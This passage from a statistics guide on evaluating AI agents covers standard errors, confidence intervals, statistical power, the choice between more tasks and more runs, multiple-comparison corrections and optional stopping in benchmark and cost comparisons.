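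If the tasks are treated as a sample, however, the binomial formula understates the standard error. Nguyen's figures imply that about two thirds of the variance is between tasks, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for the success rate on similar tasks.

Nguyen then tested a modified agent on the same 128 tasks, and it scored 4.1 points higher than the original. That is 2.9 times the standard error of a difference between two agents when the tasks are fixed (1.44 points), so the modified agent very probably does better on these tasks. But the tasks come from only 19 code repositories, and agents tend to succeed or fail together on tasks from the same repository. A test that treated repositories as the units gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04. This was above the threshold of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance, so Nguyen reported the improvement as not confirmed.

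### Miller's clustered and paired standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted standard errors from the social sciences to language-model benchmarks. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If they come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, the *clustered standard error* corrects for the similarity within each group. For $n$ scores, with $s_{i,c}$ the $i$-th score in group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ the overall mean,

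$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

The added term multiplies the deviations of each pair of scores within a group and sums the products. If scores in a group tend to be above or below the mean together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as about one observation.

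Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without clustering related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, and rose by 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test.

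Repeated agent runs are grouped by task. If every task has the same number of runs, it is enough to average the runs within each task and calculate the SEM over the task means, as Miller recommends for repeated answers to one question. With few tasks, this is also safer than the clustered formula. In the four-task example, the clustered formula gives a standard error of 0.117 instead of 0.133, and with the usual multiplier of 1.96 the interval is 0.63 to 1.09, about half as wide as the t-interval.

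The *paired standard error* is for two systems that attempt the same tasks. It comes from the differences between the systems on each task, or equivalently from the two separate standard errors and the correlation $r$ between the systems' results:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

For the dollar costs in the first section, the standard errors over the four tasks are $1.28 for A and $0.96 for B. Combining these as if the systems had attempted different tasks gives a standard error of $1.60 for the difference. But tasks that are expensive for A are also expensive for B, with a correlation of 0.98, so the paired standard error is only $0.38. B saves an average of $0.39 per task, with a 95 percent t-interval from a saving of $1.60 to an extra cost of $0.83. Even with pairing, the interval includes zero, so these four tasks don't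 establish that B is cheaper.

Separate error bars for A and B do not show this gain in precision. Miller therefore recommends reporting the difference for each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation, along with the number of questions and groups.

### Small benchmarks with pass-or-fail results

Miller's intervals rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the mean of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unsafe for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The approximation fails most visibly when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent. If an agent solves a task in all five of its runs, the binomial formula gives a standard error of zero, as if success were certain. If it solves the task in four of five, the interval extends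 to 115 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true success rate, and counted how often each type of interval contained that rate. Even with 100 questions, 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent.

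They recommend two alternatives for a single success rate. The *Wilson interval* for an observed rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ runs, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The *Wilson interval* contains every true success rate that a test would not reject given the observed result, with the standard error calculated from the rate being tested. The *Bayesian credible interval* assumes that all success rates are equally likely before any data are seen. After $k$ successes in $n$ runs, the rate has a Beta$(k+1, n-k+1)$ distribution, and the interval is its middle 95 percent.

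| Runs solved | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% | 36% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 54% to 100% |

On small benchmarks with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals. Intervals from ordinary and clustered standard errors were both unreliable. Bayesian intervals also worked best for comparing two models on the same questions.

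The main simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they draw the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. They accept that the approximation works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks. Their disagreement with Miller is therefore mainly about small benchmarks.

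The t multiplier corrects the main fault of the normal approximation, but strongly skewed costs remain a problem. De Winter's simulations imply that with three strongly skewed observations, a 95 percent t-interval would contain the true mean only about 85 percent of the time.

### The bootstrap with three values

According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), the simple bootstrap interval is too narrow when there are few observations, so it is a mistake to choose the bootstrap for small samples just because it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

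A percentile bootstrap of three runs has 3³ = 27 equally likely ordered resamples. One consists of the cheapest run three times, and another consists of the most expensive run three times. Each makes up 3.7 percent of the resamples, more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval cuts off at each end, so the interval always extends from the cheapest run to the most expensive. If costs are distributed symmetrically, each run is equally likely to fall above or below the true mean. All three fall on the same side with probability 2/8, so the interval contains the true mean only 75 percent of the time.

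With five runs, the bootstrap still understates the uncertainty. It effectively divides the squared deviations by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which reduces the standard error of B's mean cost from $0.070 to $0.063. More redraws only calculate the same narrow interval more precisely.

### Intervals or SEM bars

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) argues that most AI companies that plot error bars use ±1 standard error, which makes uncertainty look about half as large as a 95 percent interval would. Labels are often unclear too. Scale AI's leaderboard calls its bars only a "range", and Anthropic said some of its bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems, but not whether they showed a standard error or an interval. Resampling within problems leaves out the variation between problems. Arawjo names the evaluation organisation METR as an exception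 because it plots and labels 95 percent intervals.

Readers tend to treat the end of an interval bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. Arawjo suggests a bar that is solid over the 95 percent interval and fades out towards the ends of the 99.9 percent interval.

The SEM is still worth reporting as a number, because readers can use it to calculate an interval at any confidence level or to compare systems from two independent papers. Miller recommends printing it in parentheses below each mean. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* uses SEMs because they are the most common choice in experimental psychology, and gives the rule that two independent means differ significantly if they are more than about 3 SEMs apart. But this rule is for at least ten observations per group. A difference of 3 SEMs has a p-value of 0.07 with five runs per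 system, and 0.10 with three.

For three to five runs, the best choice is to plot 95 percent intervals and give the SEM, the number of observations and the unit in a table. Readers who see an SEM bar are unlikely to multiply it by 4.30 to get the 95 percent interval for three runs.

### Results sentences and captions

With so few runs, the plot should also show each run as a dot, as Krzywinski and Altman recommend for samples of about three. Five dots take no more space than a bar, and they make visible a single expensive run that a mean and an interval would hide.

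The caption should state what the bars show, how the researcher calculated them and what counts as one observation. *SemanticOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that choose experiments, names the unit in the caption of its results table, "mean ± SEM across benchmark instances", and gives the number of instances in the text. It also calls these SEMs "paired", which needs an explanation when the SEM is for a single method's mean, because pairing normally applies to a difference. For normalised costs, the caption should also name the reference cost.

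For the five-against-five example, the results sentence could read:

> On this task, System B cost $0.27 less per run than System A on average ($0.93 against $1.20), with a 95% Welch interval of $0.02 to $0.51 for the saving. Each system had five independent runs.

It should name the method because the exact two-sided Mann-Whitney test on the same runs gives p = 0.056, while this interval excludes zero. The researcher should choose between them before seeing the data. The figure caption could read:

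> The figure shows the cost per run in US dollars on one task. Each dot is one run (n = 5 per system). Horizontal lines show means, and bars show 95% t-intervals for the mean. The bar on the right shows the mean saving with its 95% Welch interval. All intervals reflect variation between runs of this task, not between tasks.

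## How many tasks and repetitions are needed

The number of runs an experiment needs depends mostly on how small a difference it must detect, which depends on the decision at stake. For a team that spends $20,000 a year on an agent, cutting that cost by 5 percent would save $1,000, which may not justify the work of switching, while cutting it by 20 percent would save $4,000. If 20 percent is the smallest saving worth acting on, the experiment should have enough runs to detect a saving of that size reliably. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which means they would miss a real 20 percent saving one time in five.

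### The power of three runs against three

With three runs per system, an exact one-sided Mann-Whitney test reaches 0.05 only if all of B's runs cost less than all of A's. The test's power is therefore the probability that this happens.

Suppose that costs follow an exponential distribution, in which most runs are fairly cheap, a few are very expensive and the standard deviation equals the mean. The chance that a given run is the cheapest is then proportional to one divided by its system's mean cost. If B's true mean is half of A's, each B run has weight 2 and each A run has weight 1. The cheapest of the six runs is B's with probability 6/9. Two B runs and three A runs remain, so the next cheapest is also B's with probability 4/7, and the third with probability 2/5:

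$$\frac{6}{9} \times \frac{4}{7} \times \frac{2}{5} = 0.15$$

A system that really halves the cost would pass the test in only 15 percent of such experiments, or 21 percent with five runs per system.

Exponentially distributed costs are an unfavourable case. The last column below instead assumes that the logarithms of the costs are normally distributed and that the costs have the typical spread in Smékal's data, a factor of 1.34.

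| True saving | Power, exponential costs | Power, typical spread of a factor of 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 19% |
| 50% | 15% | 74% |
| 75% | 33% | over 99% |

Three runs can detect a large saving on one task if the costs are fairly steady, but even then they will usually miss a saving of 20 percent.

### What low power does to published results

Comparisons with low power often miss real effects. Their significant results are also unreliable, because only unusually favourable data reach significance.

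In the exponential example, suppose A's true mean cost is $1.00 and B's is $0.50. When all three B runs are cheaper than all three A runs, and the six costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the expected gaps between them, starting from zero, are 1/9, 1/7, 1/5, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 dollars. Adding the gaps up to each cost gives an expected average of $0.27 for B's runs and $1.45 for A's. The average saving in the significant experiments is therefore $1.18, or 2.4 times the true saving of $0.50.

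In 1.2 percent of experiments, all three A runs are cheaper than every B run, although B costs half as much. A researcher who picked a winner whenever the runs fully separated, in either direction, would name the wrong system in 7 percent of those experiments.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these problems *Type M* (magnitude) and *Type S* (sign) errors. For a normally distributed estimate and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, both depend only on the size of the true effect relative to its standard error:

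| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration of significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 times | 4.5% |

If a scaffold saves 10 percent and a study measures savings with a standard error of 10 percentage points, the estimated saving must be at least 19.6 percent to be significant. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least about double the true saving.

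Gelman and Carlin give the example of a published survey in which women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Swings that large are rare in political surveys, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. The survey's standard error was 8.1 points. If the true difference was 2 points, the survey had 6 percent power, and a significant result would have the wrong sign 24 percent of the time and exaggerate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

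Power can be this low outside surveys too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports a median power of 13 percent for the randomised trials it analyses. At that power, a significant result exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9. For language models, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates both errors by simulation and finds that they grow when samples are smaller, models differ less in performance, or models agree on fewer items.

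Agent studies are more likely to exaggerate an effect than to get its sign wrong. According to *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016), sign errors become negligible once power exceeds about 30 percent, but effects can still be exaggerated up to 1.4-fold at 50 percent power. Gelman and Carlin also reject the idea that a significant result is more impressive when the study had little power.

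They also warn that the smallest worthwhile difference may be much larger than any difference likely to exist. An experiment designed to detect a 20 percent saving has good power only if the saving is at least that large, so a researcher should also calculate the power for savings that earlier work makes plausible.

### A formula for the number of runs

For larger experiments, a formula replaces the counting. Suppose each system has $n$ runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the smallest difference worth detecting is $\delta$. The difference between the two means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the test to have the desired power, $\delta$ must be at least $z_1 + z_2$ standard errors, where $z_1$ comes from the significance level and $z_2$ from the power. Solving for $n$ gives

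$$n = \frac{2(z_1 + z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, $z_1 = 1.96$ and $z_2 = 0.84$, so $n$ is about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, and halving the difference $\delta$ quadruples the number of runs. If costs on one task have a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean, detecting a 50 percent saving takes 6 runs per system, a 20 percent saving takes 36 and a 10 percent saving takes 142.

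Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate how many runs a comparison on SWE-bench Verified needs. The columns are the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiments, in percentage points:

| Difference in success rate | Runs per agent, SD 0.7 | SD 1.5 | SD 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

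A "run" here is one pass over all 500 tasks, so nine runs per agent means 4,500 attempts, and 36 runs means 18,000. These run counts don't apply to comparing two agents on a single task, because results on one task vary far more than an average over 500. The table also treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it gives the runs needed to show that one agent is better on this benchmark.

The entries of one to three runs need particular care because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test estimates it from the runs, so with few runs the difference between agents must be much larger to be significant. For the entry of two runs at a standard deviation of 0.7, the formula gives at least 80 percent power, but a t-test on two runs per agent would have only 36 percent. For the entry of three runs, the t-test has about 72 percent. At nine runs the problem is small, since a tenth run restores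 the 80 percent.

One run per agent gives no estimate of the spread. A single pass can be informative if the standard deviation is known from earlier experiments. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points per pass, a 10-point difference between two single passes is about four standard errors. That is strong evidence of a difference if the new agents vary no more than the old ones. A researcher can also compare the agents task by task with McNemar's test, which needs no repeated passes.

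The smallest run counts in the table are also too low for rank tests, since an exact test on three runs per agent never gives a p-value below 0.05. Bjarnason and colleagues list five runs as enough to detect a 5-point difference at the highest standard deviation with a threshold of 0.001, but the smallest two-sided p-value the Mann-Whitney test can give with five runs per agent is 0.008.

The formula also assumes a normal distribution, which looks reasonable for these data. A test found no significant departure from normality in 11 of the 12 configurations, although each had only ten runs. Costs on a single task are often more skewed.

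### More tasks or more runs

Most comparisons have several tasks, so a researcher has to divide the budget between adding tasks and repeating them. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the calculation starts from the log cost ratio $d_t$ of each task. It has three parts:

$$d_t = \beta + b_t + e_t$$

As in the mixed model, $\beta$ is the average effect and $b_t$ is the task's departure from it, while $e_t$ is the noise from having only a few runs. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $b_t$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the log cost of a single run. With $R$ runs per system, each system's mean log cost has variance $\sigma^2/R$, and their difference has twice that. Averaging over $T$ independent tasks divides everything by $T$:

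$$\text{variance of } \bar{d} = \frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/R}{T}$$

More tasks shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second. Take $\tau = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and a budget of 60 runs per system:

| Design | Standard error | Saving detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks × 1 run | 0.099 | 24% |
| 30 tasks × 2 runs | 0.106 | 26% |
| 20 tasks × 3 runs | 0.113 | 27% |
| 12 tasks × 5 runs | 0.126 | 30% |
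| 6 tasks × 10 runs | 0.153 | 35% |

The last column uses the normal approximation, which is optimistic for designs with few tasks. With 20 tasks, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 0.3/√20 = 0.067. One run per task is enough to calculate a valid standard error, because the spread of the task ratios includes both the variation between tasks and the variation between runs.

Miller derives the same trade-off for scores, with separate noise terms for the two models. In one of Miller's examples, each model answers a benchmark's 198 questions once, and the smallest difference detectable with 80 percent power is 13.2 percentage points. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5 points. By the same formula, it would fall only to 6.6 points with unlimited answers per question, but to 4.2 points with 1,980 different questions answered once each.

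Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove the noise. Doing so changes the agent under test, and it can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repetition can't average out. In a simple true-or-false example, setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, illustrate the limit of adding runs with a simulation of 20 tasks and 20 runs each. The standard error was 0.073 for the success rate on tasks of this kind and 0.020 for the success rate on these 20 tasks alone. Further runs could make the latter error as small as desired. They add that no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

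### When repetitions are worth buying

It is better to add repetitions when the claim is only about the tasks in the experiment. The variation between tasks then drops out of the formula, leaving $2\sigma^2/(RT)$, which depends only on the total number of runs. A team that wants to know what its four nightly jobs cost should repeat those jobs, because adding a fifth wouldn't show what the four cost.

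Repeated runs are also useful when a benchmark has too few tasks. With the values above, detecting a 20 percent saving on new tasks takes about 93 tasks with one run each. If only 20 tasks exist, it takes about 14 runs of each, or 280 runs per system instead of 93.

Building a task can cost far more than running it. If adding a task costs $c$ times as much as one run of both systems, the cheapest design for a given precision has about

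$$R = \sqrt{c \times \frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}$$

runs per task. When a new task costs as much as four such pairs of runs, this gives $\sqrt{4 \times 5.6}$, or about five runs. When tasks are free apart from their runs, it gives zero, so a single run is best.

The ratio of the two variances differs greatly between benchmarks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* ran 432 combinations of configuration and task five times each, and about 54 percent of the variance in scores was noise between identical runs. Averaging the five runs reduces the noise to about a fifth of the variance that is left, so the repetitions were well worth running. In Nguyen's study of a small coding agent, by contrast, the numbers of successes per task in two sessions correlated at 0.92, so the second session added little information about which tasks the agent could solve.

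Measuring an agent's consistency requires repetitions whatever the ratio, because a single run per task can't distinguish an unreliable agent from a hard task.

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of repeated runs on 105 mathematics problems. Eight models answered each problem three times, in two languages and with two styles of prompt. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83 percent of these reversals, and the paper recommends two runs as an economical default.

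Going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only about 5 percent. The formula predicts a small reduction when most of the variation is between problems, as it was here. The extra runs also did not change which differences were statistically significant, because the significant differences were large.

The gain in ranking stability is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap between two nearly equal models counts as a reversal. The reference ranking also includes the runs being tested, so three runs agree with it by definition, and a new set of three could produce a different order. The models answered questions directly instead of working as agents, so the recommendation to use two runs may not carry over to long agent tasks.

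### How many tasks reproduce a benchmark's verdict

Running only part of a benchmark also saves money. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used public records of completed benchmarks to find out how much of each was necessary. Huang shuffled the tasks many times and, each time, applied a decision rule to the recorded results from a fixed share of them. Each comparison had one of three outcomes: one agent was judged better by the required margin, it was judged not to be, or the comparison was left unresolved.

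A share of the tasks counted as sufficient if it met four conditions. The rule wrongly declared a lead in at most 5 percent of the cases where the full benchmark showed none, and wrongly ruled out a lead in at most 5 percent of the cases where the benchmark showed one. At most 5 percent of all cases were decided before the sample covered every group of tasks, such as each code repository, and at most 25 percent remained unresolved.

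| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed, any lead | Lead over 5 points | Lead over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (a smaller set of software issues) | 300 | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

Unresolved comparisons were a bigger obstacle than wrong verdicts. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the rule kept its errors within the limits but left 94 percent of comparisons unresolved. Reporting only the error rate would have made a quarter of the tasks look sufficient.

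Choosing only the cheapest tasks worked badly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks made up only 11.5 percent of the cost, but it never covered all the groups properly. A rule that required a decision from those tasks missed four of the five leads of more than 5 points.

These percentages should not serve as general rules. The tau-bench figures come from only four agents, and the required share of tasks depends on how far apart the recorded agents' scores are. The percentages are also the shares needed to reproduce the full benchmark's result, which may be wrong. When any lead counts, one extra success among 300 tasks decides the winner, although rerunning the same agents could easily reverse the result. SWE-bench Lite may need so many tasks partly because the rule has to reproduce such chance results.

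### Planning a comparison

A plan can start from a small pilot or from old data with repeated runs, and then proceed in four steps.

1. **Run the pilot.** Ten tasks with three runs per system are enough for a rough start. The tasks should resemble those in the main experiment. If tasks come in related groups, the pilot should include whole groups, as Miller recommends.
2. **Estimate both variances.** The average variance of the log costs within cells estimates $\sigma^2$. The variance of the task log ratios estimates $\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/R$, so subtracting $2\sigma^2/R$ leaves $\tau^2$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the three-run log ratios have a variance of 0.257, then $\tau^2 = 0.257 - 0.167 = 0.09$.
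3. **Simulate the intended test.** Generate thousands of artificial experiments with the smallest worthwhile saving, apply the planned test to each and count how often it is significant. Repeat for different numbers of tasks and runs.
4. **Fix the design.** Choose the cheapest design with enough power, and record the tasks, runs, test, direction, threshold and rules for failed runs before the main experiment starts.

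The pilot should supply the variances but not the expected saving. A promising pilot often overstates the saving by chance, so planning around its result leads to an experiment that is too small. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) shows how much such plans can vary. Hsu and Lu ran four models three times on 18 customer-service tasks and could detect differences in success rate of about 20 percentage points.

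Hsu and Lu then estimated how many tasks it would take to confirm the largest gap between any two models: 104 when the agent had all the tools itself, 249 when it worked through one assistant, and six when it had to find the right person among six specialists. They call these figures extrapolations. The estimate of six tasks is especially doubtful because it assumes that the true gap is 52 points, the largest of six observed gaps.

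The variances estimated from a pilot are uncertain too. With ten tasks, the true standard deviation of the log ratios could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The required number of tasks is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it could be more than three times the planned number. Planning with a standard deviation above the estimate is safer.

Simulation is better than the formula for small or unusual designs because it uses the actual test, including its limits on attainable p-values. Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, provides a collection of examples in R. For a signed-rank test on task-level log ratios, a short Python function is enough:

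```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import wilcoxon

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def power(tasks, runs, saving, tau=0.3, sigma=0.5, trials=10_000):
    hits = 0
    for _ in range(trials):
        effect = rng.normal(np.log(1 - saving), tau, tasks)
        a = rng.normal(0, sigma, (tasks, runs)).mean(axis=1)
        b = effect + rng.normal(0, sigma, (tasks, runs)).mean(axis=1)
        hits += wilcoxon(b - a).pvalue <= 0.05
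    return hits / trials
```

For a saving of 20 percent, the formula gives a power of about 61 percent with 60 tasks and one run each, and 50 percent with 20 tasks and three runs each. The simulated values should be slightly lower because the test must estimate the spread from the data. Setting the saving to zero checks the false-positive rate, which should be close to or below 5 percent. If the pilot's costs are strongly skewed, drawing the noise from the pilot's deviations is more realistic than using a bell curve.

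## Handling many comparisons, added runs and non-significant results

A 5 percent threshold limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent for a single test, run once, but most agent studies run several tests. Comparing four models with each other takes six. If all four are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found 19 percent in a simulation. The simulated figure is lower because tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together.

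### The Holm correction

The usual remedy comes from Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. For $m$ comparisons:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all later ones are not significant.

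An equivalent method multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$ and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Suppose a researcher tests a new system against a baseline on four tasks, with five runs per system on each, using exact one-sided rank tests:

| Task | p-value | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
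| 2 | 0.016 | 3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.056 |

The saving is significant only on the first two tasks. Task 4 is not significant, even though its own p-value is below 0.05, because task 3 was tested before it and was not significant. This rule often produces identical adjusted p-values. When *evalci* (2026) compared nine language models, three neighbouring pairs all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

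The thresholds can rise while the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5 percent. Suppose $k$ of the comparisons involve no real difference. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has rejected at most $m-k$ others, so at least $k$ comparisons remain and the threshold is at most $0.05/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ p-values is that small is at most $k \times 0.05/k$, or 5 percent. This holds even if the tests aren't independent, so several new systems can be compared with the same baseline runs.

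The correction must cover every comparison the researcher made, not just the ones in the paper. *evalci* highlights eight neighbouring pairs but corrects for all 36. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that a claim to have found the winner needs this correction, but a comparison of one pair named in advance doesn't.

Which comparisons belong in the same family is partly a matter of judgement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes 27 comparisons for one decision model and treats another model's 27 as a separate family. If all 54 had been in one family, the Holm correction would have multiplied the smallest p-value by 54 instead of 27.

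### Few runs leave room for few comparisons

An exact rank test on a few runs can't produce the very small p-values that Holm requires at the start. If the smallest attainable p-value is $p_{\min}$, the procedure can reject something only if

$$p_{\min} \le \frac{0.05}{m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \le \frac{0.05}{p_{\min}}$$

| Runs per system | Smallest one-sided p | Most comparisons, one-sided | Most comparisons, two-sided |
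|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0143 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0011 | 46 | 23 |

With four runs per system and four comparisons, no difference can be significant after a Holm correction, even if every run of the new system is cheaper than every baseline run in all four comparisons. Visentin and colleagues' soft-robot study had four runs per configuration and 32 comparisons, 26 of which were significant before correction. None would have been significant after a Holm correction over all 32. With six runs per configuration, a difference could have stayed significant after correcting for that many comparisons.

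The simplest solution is to plan fewer comparisons. A researcher can also fix their order in advance, test each at the 5 percent level and stop at the first non-significant result. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5 percent, because testing can't continue past the first comparison with no real difference unless that comparison gives a false positive. This works even with three runs per system, but a non-significant result early in the sequence prevents the researcher from testing the later comparisons.

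Extra baseline runs also help. Comparing three runs of each new system with ten shared baseline runs gives a smallest possible one-sided p-value of 1/286, which is low enough to stay significant after correcting for up to 14 comparisons.

A single primary test that combines the tasks is often the best choice. The stratified rank test on four tasks with three runs each can give a p-value as low as 1 in 160,000, and it needs no correction if it is the only test. The results for each task then appear as estimates with intervals. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* uses both separate and pooled comparisons. For successes that the agents claimed, it makes 12 comparisons, between its new agent and three baselines on each of four models. For successes that a human checked, it pools the models and makes only three. Pooling can hide a model on which the new agent does worse,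 so the paper also reports each model separately and adds a test that compares agents within each model.

*False-discovery-rate control* is more lenient. Holm limits the chance of even one false positive, whereas this approach limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value satisfies

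$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

and rejects that comparison and all those with smaller p-values. It needs a minimum share of strong results instead of very small p-values. If the strong results are all at the minimum, they must make up 29 percent of the comparisons at four runs per system and 8 percent at five. At three runs, every comparison must reach the minimum. In the soft-robot study, this method would keep all 26 results that Holm would discard. That is a sensible trade when screening many scaffolds for a follow-up experiment. It is less suitable for a paper's main claim, since the 5 percent applies to the list as a whole and not to any one entry.

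### Adding runs until the result is significant

If a researcher runs each system three times, sees no significant saving, adds two runs per system and tests again, the chance of a false positive rises. When the systems are identical, the one-sided rank test gives a false positive in 5 percent of experiments with three runs per system and 4.8 percent with five. Counting the possible rank orders shows that the whole procedure gives one in 7.75 percent of experiments. This is less than the sum of the two rates, 9.8 percent, because some experiments would give a false positive in both tests.

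Each additional test on accumulating data raises the chance of a false positive. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, the error rate rises from 5 percent to 8 percent with two tests, 14 percent with five, 25 percent with 20 and 37 percent with 100. A researcher who kept adding runs and retesting would eventually get a significant result even if the two systems were identical. In a survey cited by *Big little lies*, 15.6 percent of researchers admitted to this practice.

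Leaderboards have the same problem when people check them as results arrive. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5 percent produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51 percent of the simulated evaluations.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs and test once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the researcher can plan two or more looks at the data and divide the 5 percent between them. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at each look, about 0.029 for two equally spaced looks. The O'Brien-Fleming method is stricter at the first look than at the second, with thresholds of about 0.005 and 0.048. These values assume large samples. With few runs, the smallest possible p-value limits the plan. At three runs it is 0.05, so a first look there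 either uses the whole 5 percent or can never be significant.

One workable plan is to run each system four times and claim a saving if every run of the new system is cheaper than every run of the old one. Otherwise, the researcher runs each system a fifth time and claims a saving if $U$, calculated from all ten runs, is 3 or less. The false-positive rate of the whole plan is 1 in 30.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) applies planned looks to large benchmarks, adding 100 examples at a time. The method relies on a normal approximation, so it suits evaluations with hundreds of tasks but not a decision about whether to add a fourth run.

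*Anytime-valid* tests let researchers check for significance after every task. Khosravi and Huo's version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each task, bets half of the current capital that the new system will do better. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new system is no better, the capital cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore significant at the 5 percent level. Their method averages the capital of several gamblers with different stakes, since the best stake depends on the unknown size of the difference.

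This freedom requires more evidence. The gambler who stakes half needs eight wins in a row to pass $20, while a one-sided test on a fixed number of tasks needs only five. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that anytime-valid testing on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard roughly doubled the threshold and left one more pair of models unresolved.

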